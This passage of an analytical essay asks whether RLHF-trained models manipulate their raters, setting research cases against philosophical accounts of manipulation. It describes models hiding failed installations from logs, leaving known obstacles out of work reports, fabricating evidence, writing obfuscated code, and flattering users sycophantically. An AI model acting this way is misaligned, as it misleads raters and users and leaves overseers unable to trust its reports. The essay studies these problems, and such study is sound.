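underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

If the rater thinks a run is worth 4 but it is really worth 1, the overestimation error is 3 and the underestimation error is 0. Ordinary RLHF maximises G_obs because the rater's choices carry no information about what she cannot see.

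In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. The rater reads a log of what happened. The agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages. If CUDA then fails to install, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, just as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

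Installing only the drivers is worth 1 point, and installing CUDA as well is worth 11. If CUDA visibly fails to install, the total is −4. Hiding the failure lowers the total to −5, because the rater would object to the concealment if she knew about it. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a rater who sees only the drivers in the log thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failure. She will value that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

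| | Rater's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows it | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the log hides it | −2 | −5 |
| Average for an agent that shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average for an agent that hides errors | 4.5 | 3 |

The agent that hides errors is worse but looks better, so RLHF will favour it. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, which they define as raising both the average overestimation error and the rater's estimate of the agent's performance, compared with the best strategy. The definition doesn't mention the agent's intentions.

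Hiding errors stops being worthwhile if the rater is suspicious enough. With these numbers, she would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above five-sixths when the log shows only the drivers. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of a simulated rater, the agents changed their behaviour at exactly the predicted threshold.

But a rater's suspicion can also lead the agent to do worse. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten, and the rater is 90 per cent sure that a log showing only the drivers hides a failure. The agent would do best to install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, but the rater would value that log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors visible is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater would value it correctly. RLHF therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*: the agent reduces how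 much the rater underestimates its work on average, but the true result is worse. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, any strategy that RLHF prefers but that is not really the best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Such a strategy looks better than the best one but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger than the best strategy's gap. That gap equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error, so the preferred strategy must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error or both.

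The result depends on the rater's beliefs staying fixed. If she knew the agent's strategy and reasoned perfectly about it, her estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear. A real annotator who caught an agent hiding errors would probably become more suspicious. The theory may therefore be a better fit for many users who each see one log than for an experienced annotator who sees hundreds.

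Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training process an exact description of the rater's beliefs, so that it could account for what she had not seen. This led to the best strategy in three of four small experiments, but it failed in the CUDA example with even odds. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the training process can't infer from the rater's choices how she would value each case.

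### When the better answer really does win

RLHF can also train a model to do something nobody wants even when raters judge every comparison correctly. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) explain how in *Alignment Tampering*. Raters compare answers that the model itself has written, and each comparison records which answer was better but not why. If the model's good answers also tend to have some unrelated feature, the reward model may learn to reward that feature. They call it alignment tampering when a model influences its own preference data in this way and RLHF then strengthens unwanted behaviour.

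To demonstrate it, Hahm and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write good answers that contained the word "AI" and poor answers that did not. It did this mostly when the prompt contained the phrase "can you". Another model, GPT-4.1, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. In 41 per cent of the pairs only the best answer contained "AI", and in 0.1 per cent only the worst did. In a separate survey of human raters, the figures were 36 per cent and 1.3 per cent.

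After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Yet when two answers were otherwise similar, the rater, GPT-4.1, chose the one without the word 79 per cent of the time.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine more harmful biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and statements favouring the model's own survival. This time they generated several answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, and all nine biases became more common. The effect depended on the link with quality, since the word "AI" did not spread when answers with and without it were about equally good. But when the answers containing it were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 still raised its share from 11 to 33 per cent.

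"Tampering" is a strong word for this, since the researchers built the link between quality and bias themselves. They leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. The experiment shows that perfectly accurate raters would not be enough to prevent undeserved reward. But it is a poor test of what manipulation is, because the raters weren't misled. They chose the better answer, which also had the unwanted feature.

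### Two cases from OpenAI's products

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered people. OpenAI reported that it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This time real users had done some of the rating, because the update added a reward signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

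Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. A trial that measures whether people like a model is unlikely to reveal that it has learned to please them too much.

This is the best evidence that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the clicks. OpenAI gave no figures, described its explanation as an early assessment, and had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. Such a memory could supply the kind of cue that the chatbots in the therapy experiment used to pick out susceptible users. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no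 evidence of a broad effect. The company described a general shift towards flattery, not flattery aimed at the users most likely to reward it.

The second case is about work reports. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the company's report that in its safety tests the two models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example. Added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, made the omissions much less common.

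A reader of such a report is in much the same position as the rater with the CUDA log, because a report that leaves out an obstacle looks like a report of work that went smoothly. We can also be more confident than with the wrong programs that the models had the relevant information, because these obstacles came up in their own work.

The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes how finished models behave in tests. It doesn't establish that a rater, human or AI, rewarded such omissions during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. That would fit with raters having rewarded the omissions, but it is an opinion and not a measurement. There are also more innocent explanations. For instance, OpenAI says the new models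 produce less text for the same work, and a model that has learned to be brief may drop the sentence about the missing file along with less important ones.

### Eight test cases

The experiments and incidents so far provide seven kinds of undeserved approval for testing the accounts of manipulation. The eighth case, a correct answer with clear, sound working, is a control, because any account that implies it is manipulation is too broad.

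| Case | What the model does | What the rater sees | What is false or missing | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Supports a wrong answer with invented quotations or statistics | Specific, relevant-looking support | The evidence is false | Moderate: an example with a human rater from the faulty reading runs, and a clear increase with an AI juror |
| Selective quotation | Quotes real fragments in support of a wrong answer | Genuine quotations | The context that would show they don't support it | Weak: an example with a human rater, from the same runs |
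| Hidden fallacy | Argues smoothly for a wrong answer | An argument that seems to hold together | One step does not follow | Weak: an example with a human rater, from the same runs |
| Unreadable program | Writes a wrong program in tangled code | Code too hard to follow in the time allowed | A structure in which the error would show | Moderate: measured across many programs, but only ten human raters |
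| Program fitted to simple tests | Writes a wrong program that passes easy tests | Passed tests | The harder inputs on which it fails | Moderate: the same ten raters, after training that rewarded passing two simple tests |
| Suppressed error | Hides a failure or leaves it out of a report | A log or report with no sign of trouble | The failure | Strong in Lang and colleagues' theory and with simulated users; GPT-6.2 omits obstacles, but the cause is unknown |
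| Targeted flattery | Encourages the harmful plans of users who will reward it, and advises others properly | A warm, supportive reply | The risks, and the fact that other users get different advice | Strong with Williams and colleagues' simulated users; with real users, GPT-4o shows only general flattery |
| Well-presented correct answer (control) | Gives a correct answer with clear, sound working | The answer and the reasons for it | Nothing | Not in dispute |

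## Can a model manipulate without intending to?

If a person invented statistics to get a wrong answer approved, or encouraged an addict in return for a good review, most people would call it manipulation. The models in the test cases did much the same things, but nobody has shown that they meant to. Many definitions of manipulation require the manipulator to have intentions. If those definitions are right, there may be no manipulation in any of the eight cases, even if the answers bypassed the raters' reasoning, influenced them secretly or played on a bias.

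### What a manipulator has to intend

The strictest requirement resembles the usual definition of deception. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) describes the traditional view that a deceiver intends to give someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. On this view, a model that counts fourteen sevens because it overlooks 49 and 98 has made a mistake, however persuasive its working. To show that it deceived the rater, one would have to show that it had the right number and gave the wrong one.

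*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language, advises caution with words like "deception" until an experiment has shown that a model keeps track of the truth separately from what it tells people. For most of the test cases, no experiment has shown this. Wen and colleagues' failed probe gives no evidence that their programming model knew which programs were wrong. The closest case is GPT-6.2, which encountered obstacles and left them out of its reports.

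*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency people attribute to them. According to one theory it considers, a model's words are about the world because the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if the theory is true, it doesn't follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally.

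So one answer is that these cases are not manipulation and developers simply have a faulty training signal. But a lack of strong evidence that models have intentions is not evidence that they have none. Under this answer, whether models manipulate also depends on a dispute in the philosophy of mind that may last a long time.

The strict requirement may be wrong even for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how she does it. The manipulator need not realise that she is manipulating anyone. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them, although she has no conscious intention of doing so. Young children also seem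 able to manipulate their parents before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require.

Baron and Manne set weaker conditions for manipulation, but a model may still not meet them. Joan has a mind that could have an unconscious motive, and Manne thinks her behaviour would not be manipulative without some such motive. Recklessness also seems to require someone who could have taken more care, which is why we don't call a flood reckless.

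### Behaviour that exists because it works

In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Jessica Pepp and three co-authors begin their account of manipulation with the influence itself rather than with whoever exerts it. Some philosophers already define manipulation mainly by its effect on the target. Allen Wood, for example, describes it as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's rational decision-making, and holds that an institution such as advertising can manipulate people even though it has no state of mind.

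An account of manipulation that ignores the manipulator's mind altogether includes too much. Pepp and her co-authors imagine Jane, who has a superstitious fear of stepping on cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, feels afraid and changes her stride. The mud caused a false belief and an unwarranted emotion, but it didn't manipulate her.

They therefore add the condition that a behaviour or feature manipulates someone only if it occurs partly *because* it tends to have that influence on them or on relevantly similar targets. The mud fails this condition because its resemblance to a crack has nothing to do with Jane's fear of cracks. Joan's presents meet it, since she sends them partly because they can make relatives feel guilty. An advertising algorithm that shows people whatever they are likely to click on also meets it.

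RLHF fits the condition unusually well, since raters' approval of an answer makes similar answers more common. If a model came to invent statistics this way, it does so partly because invented statistics convince people. A model that picked up the same habit only from its training text would not meet the condition, even if it fooled the same rater. Similarly, a person's false statement can be a mistake or a deliberate trick, depending on how it came about.

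The condition also separates cases that look alike. The word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiment fails it, because the word spread by accompanying good answers, not by persuading anyone. The unreadable programs probably fail it too. Their reward came from a rule that ran two simple tests without examining the code itself, so the tangled structure can't have become common because it confused readers. If human raters had supplied the reward, the same code might have met the condition.

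This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Clear, correct working also becomes more common because it wins approval, so a definition still has to specify which kinds of influence are bad.

Pepp and her co-authors leave open whether their condition captures what people now mean by manipulation, but they are more confident that it would be a useful meaning to adopt. The condition picks out things that will have the same bad influence again, unlike a streak of mud, and regulators could apply it without having to prove what someone or something was thinking.

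People who want to keep intention in the definition can describe machines' influence in other ways. Pepp and her co-authors discuss the option of saying that machines manipulate only in a loose sense, as detectives say that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary. In another chapter, Sven Nyholm calls such influence "manipulation-like". He follows Baron in treating manipulativeness as a vice and argues that current machines are not moral agents of the kind that can have vices. But they can do some of what manipulators do and can belong to human-machine teams that manipulate people.

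These views disagree about how to use the word "manipulation" and about blame, but they hardly disagree about what happens to a rater. If a definition mentions intention, we can therefore still apply it to a trained model by replacing intention with Pepp's condition, as long as we don't then blame the model as we would a person.

### Acting as if

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, try to keep something of intention without attributing a mind to the system. They divide manipulation into four components:

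- **Incentive:** influencing a person in this way increases the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off, for instance compared with what would have happened without it.

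RLHF creates the incentive by design, because an answer can get a high rating only through the rater's judgement. But a model may never discover the trick that its reward favours, and a model with random settings could mislead someone by chance. Carroll and colleagues include intent to separate chance cases from a reliable pattern. Without that condition, a model that happened to try one covert, harmful reply while exploring would count as a manipulator.

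Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, but one definition is simple enough to try on the graphics-driver example from Lang and colleagues. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports Ward and co-authors' proposal that an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. An outcome meets this definition if the alternative policy would be just as good for the agent were the outcome guaranteed anyway.

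The agent that hid failed installations earned 4.5 on average from the rater's estimates, and the agent that showed them earned 3.5. Suppose the rater were certain to form the same overly favorable impression of a failed installation, valuing it at −2, even when the log showed the error. The agent that shows errors would then also earn 4.5, so hiding them would have no advantage. By this test, the agent hid the errors in order to create that impression. This result assumes that the reward is what the agent wants.

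In Tarsney's summary, Carroll and colleagues count a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbots fit this definition well because they singled out the users who would reward harmful encouragement, as someone with a plan would. A single fallacy about open-access journals fits it much less well, since a model that argued badly by accident would produce the same text.

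Tarsney objects that the words "as if" bring back most of the difficulty. A system may keep pushing people in the same direction even if its behaviour as a whole doesn't make sense as the pursuit of any goal. For example, a model could flatter users in one conversation and scold them in the next, and still leave most of them overconfident.

### Model, training process or company

If a rater has been manipulated, what was responsible? The finished model wrote the answer, but it may have no information about raters. When Lang and colleagues made their simulated rater more suspicious, the agents stopped hiding errors because the training process adapted them to the new rater's choices, not because they detected her suspicion.

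Yet it is odd to blame the training process. Some orchids resemble female bees because flowers that attracted males were more likely to be pollinated. Natural selection explains the resemblance, but the flower fools the bee, and nobody thinks selection intended that. In much the same way, training explains why a model has learned to produce convincing quotations, but the model fools the raters, and training has no intentions.

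*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), an analysis of European law, suggests attributing intentions to an AI system based on its designer's intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the system's foreseeable effects. A developer is unlikely to intend to mislead its annotators, because it pays them to find mistakes and misleading them would spoil its own data. Foreseeable effects are a more promising basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the view that an algorithm can be manipulative because its designer did not take enough care to prevent manipulation. OpenAI may have shown such a lack of care when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

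A lack of care is a good reason to blame a developer, but a poor test of whether manipulation took place. Suppose two companies release identical models, one after running every known check and the other after running none. Their raters read the same fabricated statistics and approve the same wrong answers. It would be strange if only the second company's raters had been manipulated. It seems better to say that the model manipulates the raters, if anything does, and that the company is responsible for it. Carroll and colleagues also hold designers responsible for their systems, whether or not the systems have intent.

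### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk builds a lack of care into the definition itself, but it concerns the choice of method, not the developer's diligence. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues against the covertness account and defines manipulative action by two conditions:

1. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
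2. The manipulator disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A car salesman who believes you need the car still manipulates you if he appeals to your pride and would have done so whether or not the appeal showed you why you need it. The second condition is about how he chose his method, so good motives don't rule out manipulation. A parent who tricks a toddler into putting on a coat also manipulates, though Klenk thinks this sort of manipulation is often permissible.

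Klenk originally called this careless influence, but changed the word to "indifferent" in a later post, *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), because manipulators often plan with great care. Klenk also clarifies there that the aim in the first condition need not be an intention. It can be a function, such as a video recommender's function of keeping people watching. The test is then whether the goal of revealing reasons helps to explain the choice of method. For the recommender it does not, since the system may offer an extremist video because people keep watching, whether or not the video gives them any reason to.

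A model trained on approval alone seems to meet both conditions. Its answers have the function of winning approval, and training rewards it for showing the rater good reasons only when doing so wins approval. This remains true when the model solves the sevens problem correctly and the rater follows the explanation, sees that it is sound and approves. On the indifference account, this answer is manipulative too, so the account fails on the control case.

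Klenk accepts a similar result for people. In an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks such arguments will win the election, and she would use slogans if they worked better. Klenk regards her as manipulative. He answers the objection that his account counts too much as manipulation by treating manipulation as a neutral category. Much of it, including a good deal of ordinary selling, may be harmless.

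This helps us judge policies, but it is a flaw in a test for individual answers. The politician's good arguments tell us little about what she will do next week, and the correct answer to the sevens problem tells us little about how the same model will argue when it is wrong. Anyone deciding whether to trust the model should want to know that. But the voters who heard sound arguments and the rater who checked a sound explanation have no grounds for complaint so far. Klenk's account allows for this. He says that his two conditions define acting manipulatively, and that *being manipulated* needs a separate account.

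The first condition also keeps the account from classing every model as manipulative. A model rewarded only for choosing the correct option, like the one in Wen and colleagues' control run, has no function of winning over a rater. It may explain itself badly, but it isn't manipulative on this account. Most commercial models fall in between, because their rewards mix approval with correctness and other things, and Klenk says little about how large a part the goal of revealing reasons must play. The 2024 post acknowledges that the view could class too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

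### Indifference to the truth

An experiment on bullshit, a related idea, shows how one might measure indifference. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth in order to avoid it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this indifference to truth in language models before and after RLHF.

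The experiment used a simulated shop in which an assistant helped a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature. The customer could see only the prices. The researchers controlled whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked the feature, or didn't know either way. Another model then classified what the assistant had claimed about the product. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8b, which had already been tuned for customers' immediate satisfaction.

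| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was there, before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing either way | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The assistant still made the claim more often when it was true, so it did not become completely indifferent to the truth. But the association between the facts and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

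Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the assistant had become confused or had merely stopped reporting what it knew. They put the question to it in multiple-choice form and treated the probability it gave to each option as its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" compares these beliefs with the assistant's claims:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between how likely the model thinks a statement is to be true and whether it asserts it. An honest speaker has an r close to 1 and a consistent liar has one close to −1, so both score near 0. A speaker whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores near 1. After RLHF, the assistant's claims changed much more than its estimated beliefs. This is some evidence of the double bookkeeping that *Lessons from a Chimp* asks for, although a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not reflect what guides it when it talks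 to a customer.

Indifference to truth is narrower than Klenk's indifference to reasons. If an adviser truthfully says that a fund has had strong returns but leaves out its high risks, the claim matches his belief, so the index would not detect a problem. Liang and colleagues count such half-truths separately, as "paltering". On Klenk's account, the adviser is manipulative if he chose the remark only because it sells. Gorin's politician, who has said nothing false or misleading, is also manipulative on this account. The shop assistant's case fits both ideas, because telling a customer that a product has a feature it lacks gives her no real reason to buy it.

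### Where the rater ends up

Tarsney defines deception and manipulation by their effects on the listener, without reference to the speaker. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs away from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move her choices away from those she would endorse under the same conditions. In semi-ideal conditions, she has seen all the available relevant information and had enough time to think, though she may still reason badly or reach a false conclusion. Tarsney keeps the standard this modest so that researchers can put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they conclude.

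Suppose a rater's confidence, or credence, that an answer is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.75 after she reads the model's argument. Whether the argument was deceptive depends on the credence she would have reached after careful study. The table gives her distance from that credence in two ways, as a simple difference and as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Tarsney suggests the divergence for more complicated cases.

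| Credence after careful study | Difference, before → after | Divergence, before → after | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 → 0.65 | 0.37 → 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.45 → 0.20 | 0.49 → 0.14 | No |
| 0.55 | 0.05 → 0.20 | 0.005 → 0.09 | Yes |

In the last row, the argument moves the rater in the right direction but much too far. A correct answer can therefore be deceptive if it makes a weak case look strong. The control case passes easily because sound working brings the rater closer to what she would conclude with more time.

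A model can also deceive someone without leading her to a worse choice. Wen and colleagues' programmers earned the same for answering "unsure" as for a wrong verdict at the 75 per cent level. A wrong program that moved a programmer from "unsure" to such a verdict therefore deceived her without reducing her pay. The program was manipulative if she cared about judging it correctly, because it led her to a choice she would regard as worse, but not if she cared only about her pay.

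The reading task nearly provides the semi-ideal conditions. Almost everything relevant to a question about a story is in the story, and the readers who settled the correct answers had no time limit, unlike Wen and colleagues' raters. The untimed readers are still an imperfect stand-in, because Tarsney asks what the individual rater would endorse, and she might have disagreed with them. Wen and colleagues also compared the trained model's arguments with the initial model's, not with having no argument at all. Their results suggest that the trained model's wrong answers were more deceptive than the initial model's, but don't show how far either model moved a rater from her starting view.

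Tarsney's account fits other test cases less well. It defines "available" information as whatever is available to humanity, such as records on the public internet. An error message that an agent discarded is not available in that sense, so a rater in semi-ideal conditions might never learn about the failed installation. Suppressing an error is among the clearest cases of misleading a rater, so the definition should probably include whatever the system had access to. The account also implies that a therapy chatbot does not manipulate a user by encouraging him to take drugs, however harmful that is, if he would still want to take them after hearing all the risks and thinking it over. Tarsney accepts such consequences because the alternative is to let developers decide what people ought to want.

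In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger objects that behavioural definitions miss what makes strategic deception dangerous. They don't distinguish simple misleading output from the output of a system that represents the truth, wants someone to believe otherwise and acts accordingly. They also give researchers little idea what to look for inside a model. Berger proposes attributing belief-like and desire-like states to a system according to the role they play in guiding its behaviour. On this account, even a thermostat has very simple versions of these states.

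Tarsney answers that a system able to talk people into harmful choices is dangerous whatever is going on inside it, though he concedes that internal states could help predict how widely it will mislead people. The two definitions serve different purposes. A developer who wants to know whether ratings are reliable needs Tarsney's definition first, because a rater who approves a wrong answer damages the training data equally whether or not the model had a plan.

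Honest mistakes are a harder problem for the outcome account. A tutor who repeats a misprint from a good textbook moves a pupil away from what she would believe after proper study, but it seems wrong to call the tutor a deceiver. Tarsney can reply that he is proposing a stricter standard for AI systems, not describing how we judge people. But then "deceptive" no longer distinguishes the initial model's mistakes from what training added. Pepp's condition would restore the distinction by counting a persuasive wrong answer as deceptive only if it had become more common partly because answers like it persuade.

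## Do these models bypass their raters' reason?

Pepp's condition does not specify what is bad about the influence. The usual proposal is that manipulation bypasses or damages a person's reasoning. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) says this is philosophers' dominant view of manipulation, if they have one, but thinks it is false. Gorin uses "reasoning" to cover logic as well as revising your beliefs in the light of new information, weighing options against your own values, and acting on your judgement of what you have most reason to do.

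Whether the raters were manipulated depends heavily on the version of the proposal. Some versions count almost nothing as manipulation, while others are so broad that they include dressing up for a date.

### Influence that involves no deliberation

The narrowest version takes subliminal advertising as its model. Suppose a message that flashed by too quickly to notice could make people buy a Coke without giving it any thought. That would clearly bypass reason, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that real subliminal advertising is almost certainly much weaker. Gorin mentions two other invented cases: a man with a device that controls another person's choices by acting on that person's brain, and a dean who has psychologists brainwash a lecturer into working harder.

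None of the eight test cases is like this. The rater who accepted the invented statistics gave them as a reason for agreeing. The rater who read the "green" journals argument considered its logic and found it reasonable. Programmers wrote tests and ran them. Someone who reads a log with a missing error message draws an inference from the rest of the log. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering reply may not think for long, but the reply still influences him through what it says.

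A time limit doesn't change this. Readers who had three minutes for a fifteen-minute passage couldn't think the question through, but they did think about the argument they were given. The researchers set the same limit for both versions of the model, so it alone can't explain why raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained one. It would be different if a model had learned to use up the time, say by padding its answers so that raters couldn't finish reading them.

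The unreadable program comes closer to bypassing the rater's reason. The rater gave up trying to follow it, and so never considered an error that clearer code might have revealed. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft, Barnhill describes a similar tactic that the political theorist Robert Goodin identified. A member of Congress gives a speech full of acronyms and unfamiliar government programmes, then holds up a chart with one red line pointing down and announces that the economy will tank if the bill passes. Her listeners accept the chart because it is the only part they understand. The rater also had something simple to fall back on, a row of passed tests. But the rater had chosen and written those tests, which is deliberation by any ordinary standard.

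So on the strict version, the models did not manipulate their raters. This is a weak result, because the strict version also excludes nearly everything people call manipulation, including gaslighting and guilt trips. A guilt trip doesn't count, for example, because the victim usually thinks about it a great deal.

### Non-rational means, and too little reflection

A broader version counts any influence that works by non-rational means, even if the target is deliberating at the time. The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, for example, describe psychological manipulation as changing a person's mental processes other than those involved in understanding. The standard objection is that this counts a lot of harmless behaviour as manipulation. Barnhill's counterexample is asking someone out in a cute, flirtatious way. Showing a smoker a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs may not teach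 them anything new, but it isn't obviously manipulative, and neither is asking a child how she would feel if somebody did that to her.

One could reply that appropriate emotions are part of good reasoning, so appeals to them are rational. But then we need a way to tell which appeals to emotion are appropriate, which is more or less what the definition was supposed to provide.

This version isn't much use for raters because it wrongly treats tidy formatting as more suspect than invented statistics. If tidy layout makes a rater slightly more willing to approve a correct answer, the control case involves non-rational influence. But the invented statistics work through the rater's understanding, since the rater saw that they would support the conclusion if they were true and therefore drew that conclusion.

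The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a version in which manipulation comes in degrees. Roughly, influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. How much reflection is sufficient must depend on the decision. Choosing a chocolate bar takes very little, but a rater's job is mostly to reflect, so the standard for raters should be high. Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough for the legal right against manipulation that he proposes.

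The bypassing account handles several cases well. The tangled program gives the rater little to reflect on, and the edited log leaves out the event that most needed reflection. The therapy chatbot offers encouragement where its user needed advice. The control case fits too, because sound working encourages the rater to check it. But fabricated evidence is again a problem, because the rater did reflect on the statistics. A more reflective rater might have found them even more convincing, unless she also looked them up.

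### Influence that makes deliberation worse

Gorin objects to the bypassing account with the example of Jones, a presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones keeps quoting Scripture in his speeches, though he strongly doubts its truth and God's existence. The voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him. His plan works only because they notice the references, infer something about him, and compare it with what they want in a president. He relies on their reasoning, and he still seems to manipulate them. The model with the invented statistics won its approval in the same way.

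A defender of the dominant view can reply that Jones *subverted* the voters' reasoning even though he didn't bypass it. Gorin considers three readings of "subvert" and finds counterexamples to each:

- **Interfering with reasoning.** Officials who frighten the public in order to pass a security law do this. But consider a doctor who gets an elderly patient to refuse a treatment by quoting the death rate instead of the survival rate, the surgeon's choice in reverse. He doesn't put her into a state in which she can't think. He uses a flaw in her reasoning that was already there.
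- **Stopping reasoning from serving the person's own aims.** This covers the doctor. It doesn't cover a man who hopes to inherit from his cousin and argues him out of his belief in God, knowing that the cousin will then see no reason to go on living. Given what the cousin believes, his reasoning works perfectly.
- **Leading people away from what they really have reason to do.** This arguably covers the cousin. But suppose I give you sensible advice for two months so that you will believe an enormous lie later, and then I have to leave the country before I can tell it. Gorin thinks the advice was manipulative, although all of it was good.

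The advice seems manipulative only because of the plan behind it. A model's correct answers also make raters trust it, but in the experiments on wrong answers, the reward scored each answer separately and gave no credit for building up trust to use later. Correct answers can't have become more common there because they made a later lie easier to believe, so the control case seems to hold even if Gorin is right about the advice.

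More recent definitions of manipulation drop the idea that it bypasses reason but keep the idea that it damages reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes three. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Gorin later defined it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, which is close to Klenk's indifference account. Massimo Renzo defines it as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. On Renzo's view, the manipulator needs the victim's reasoning to work because he uses it to manipulate them.

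This describes the fabricated evidence better than anything so far. The invented statistics worked because the rater was trying to respond to evidence, as a good rater should, and they would have had no effect on a rater who ignored it.

The table applies the three broader versions to the test cases and uses Renzo's definition for the last column. On the strict version, every entry would be "no". The table leaves out intention, but Pepp's condition can stand in for it.

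| Case | Non-rational means | Too little reflection | Deliberation made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Selective quotation | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Hidden fallacy | No | No | Yes |
| Unreadable program | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Program fitted to simple tests | No | No | Doubtful |
| Suppressed error | No | Yes | Yes |
| Targeted flattery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
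| Well-presented correct answer (control) | Partly, if layout helps | No | No |

The program fitted to simple tests is a doubtful case of bypassing reason, because nothing seems to have gone wrong in the rater's thinking. She wrote sensible tests, the program passed them, and she drew the natural conclusion. She had too little evidence, but she couldn't have gathered much more in ten minutes.

That case also shows the main difficulty with definitions of this kind, which is that "reason" has several meanings and a definition has to specify one. If a person's reasons depend on what she believes, the rater who accepted the invented statistics responded correctly to her reasons, and nobody interfered with her response. Fabricated evidence makes her response to reasons worse only if reasons are facts, such as the absence of those figures from the passage. But on that reading the program fitted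 to simple tests should probably count too, since its failure on harder inputs is a reason to reject it. The factual reading seems better for raters, because developers use ratings to find out whether answers are correct, not whether raters were sensible given what they saw.

### True evidence, badly chosen

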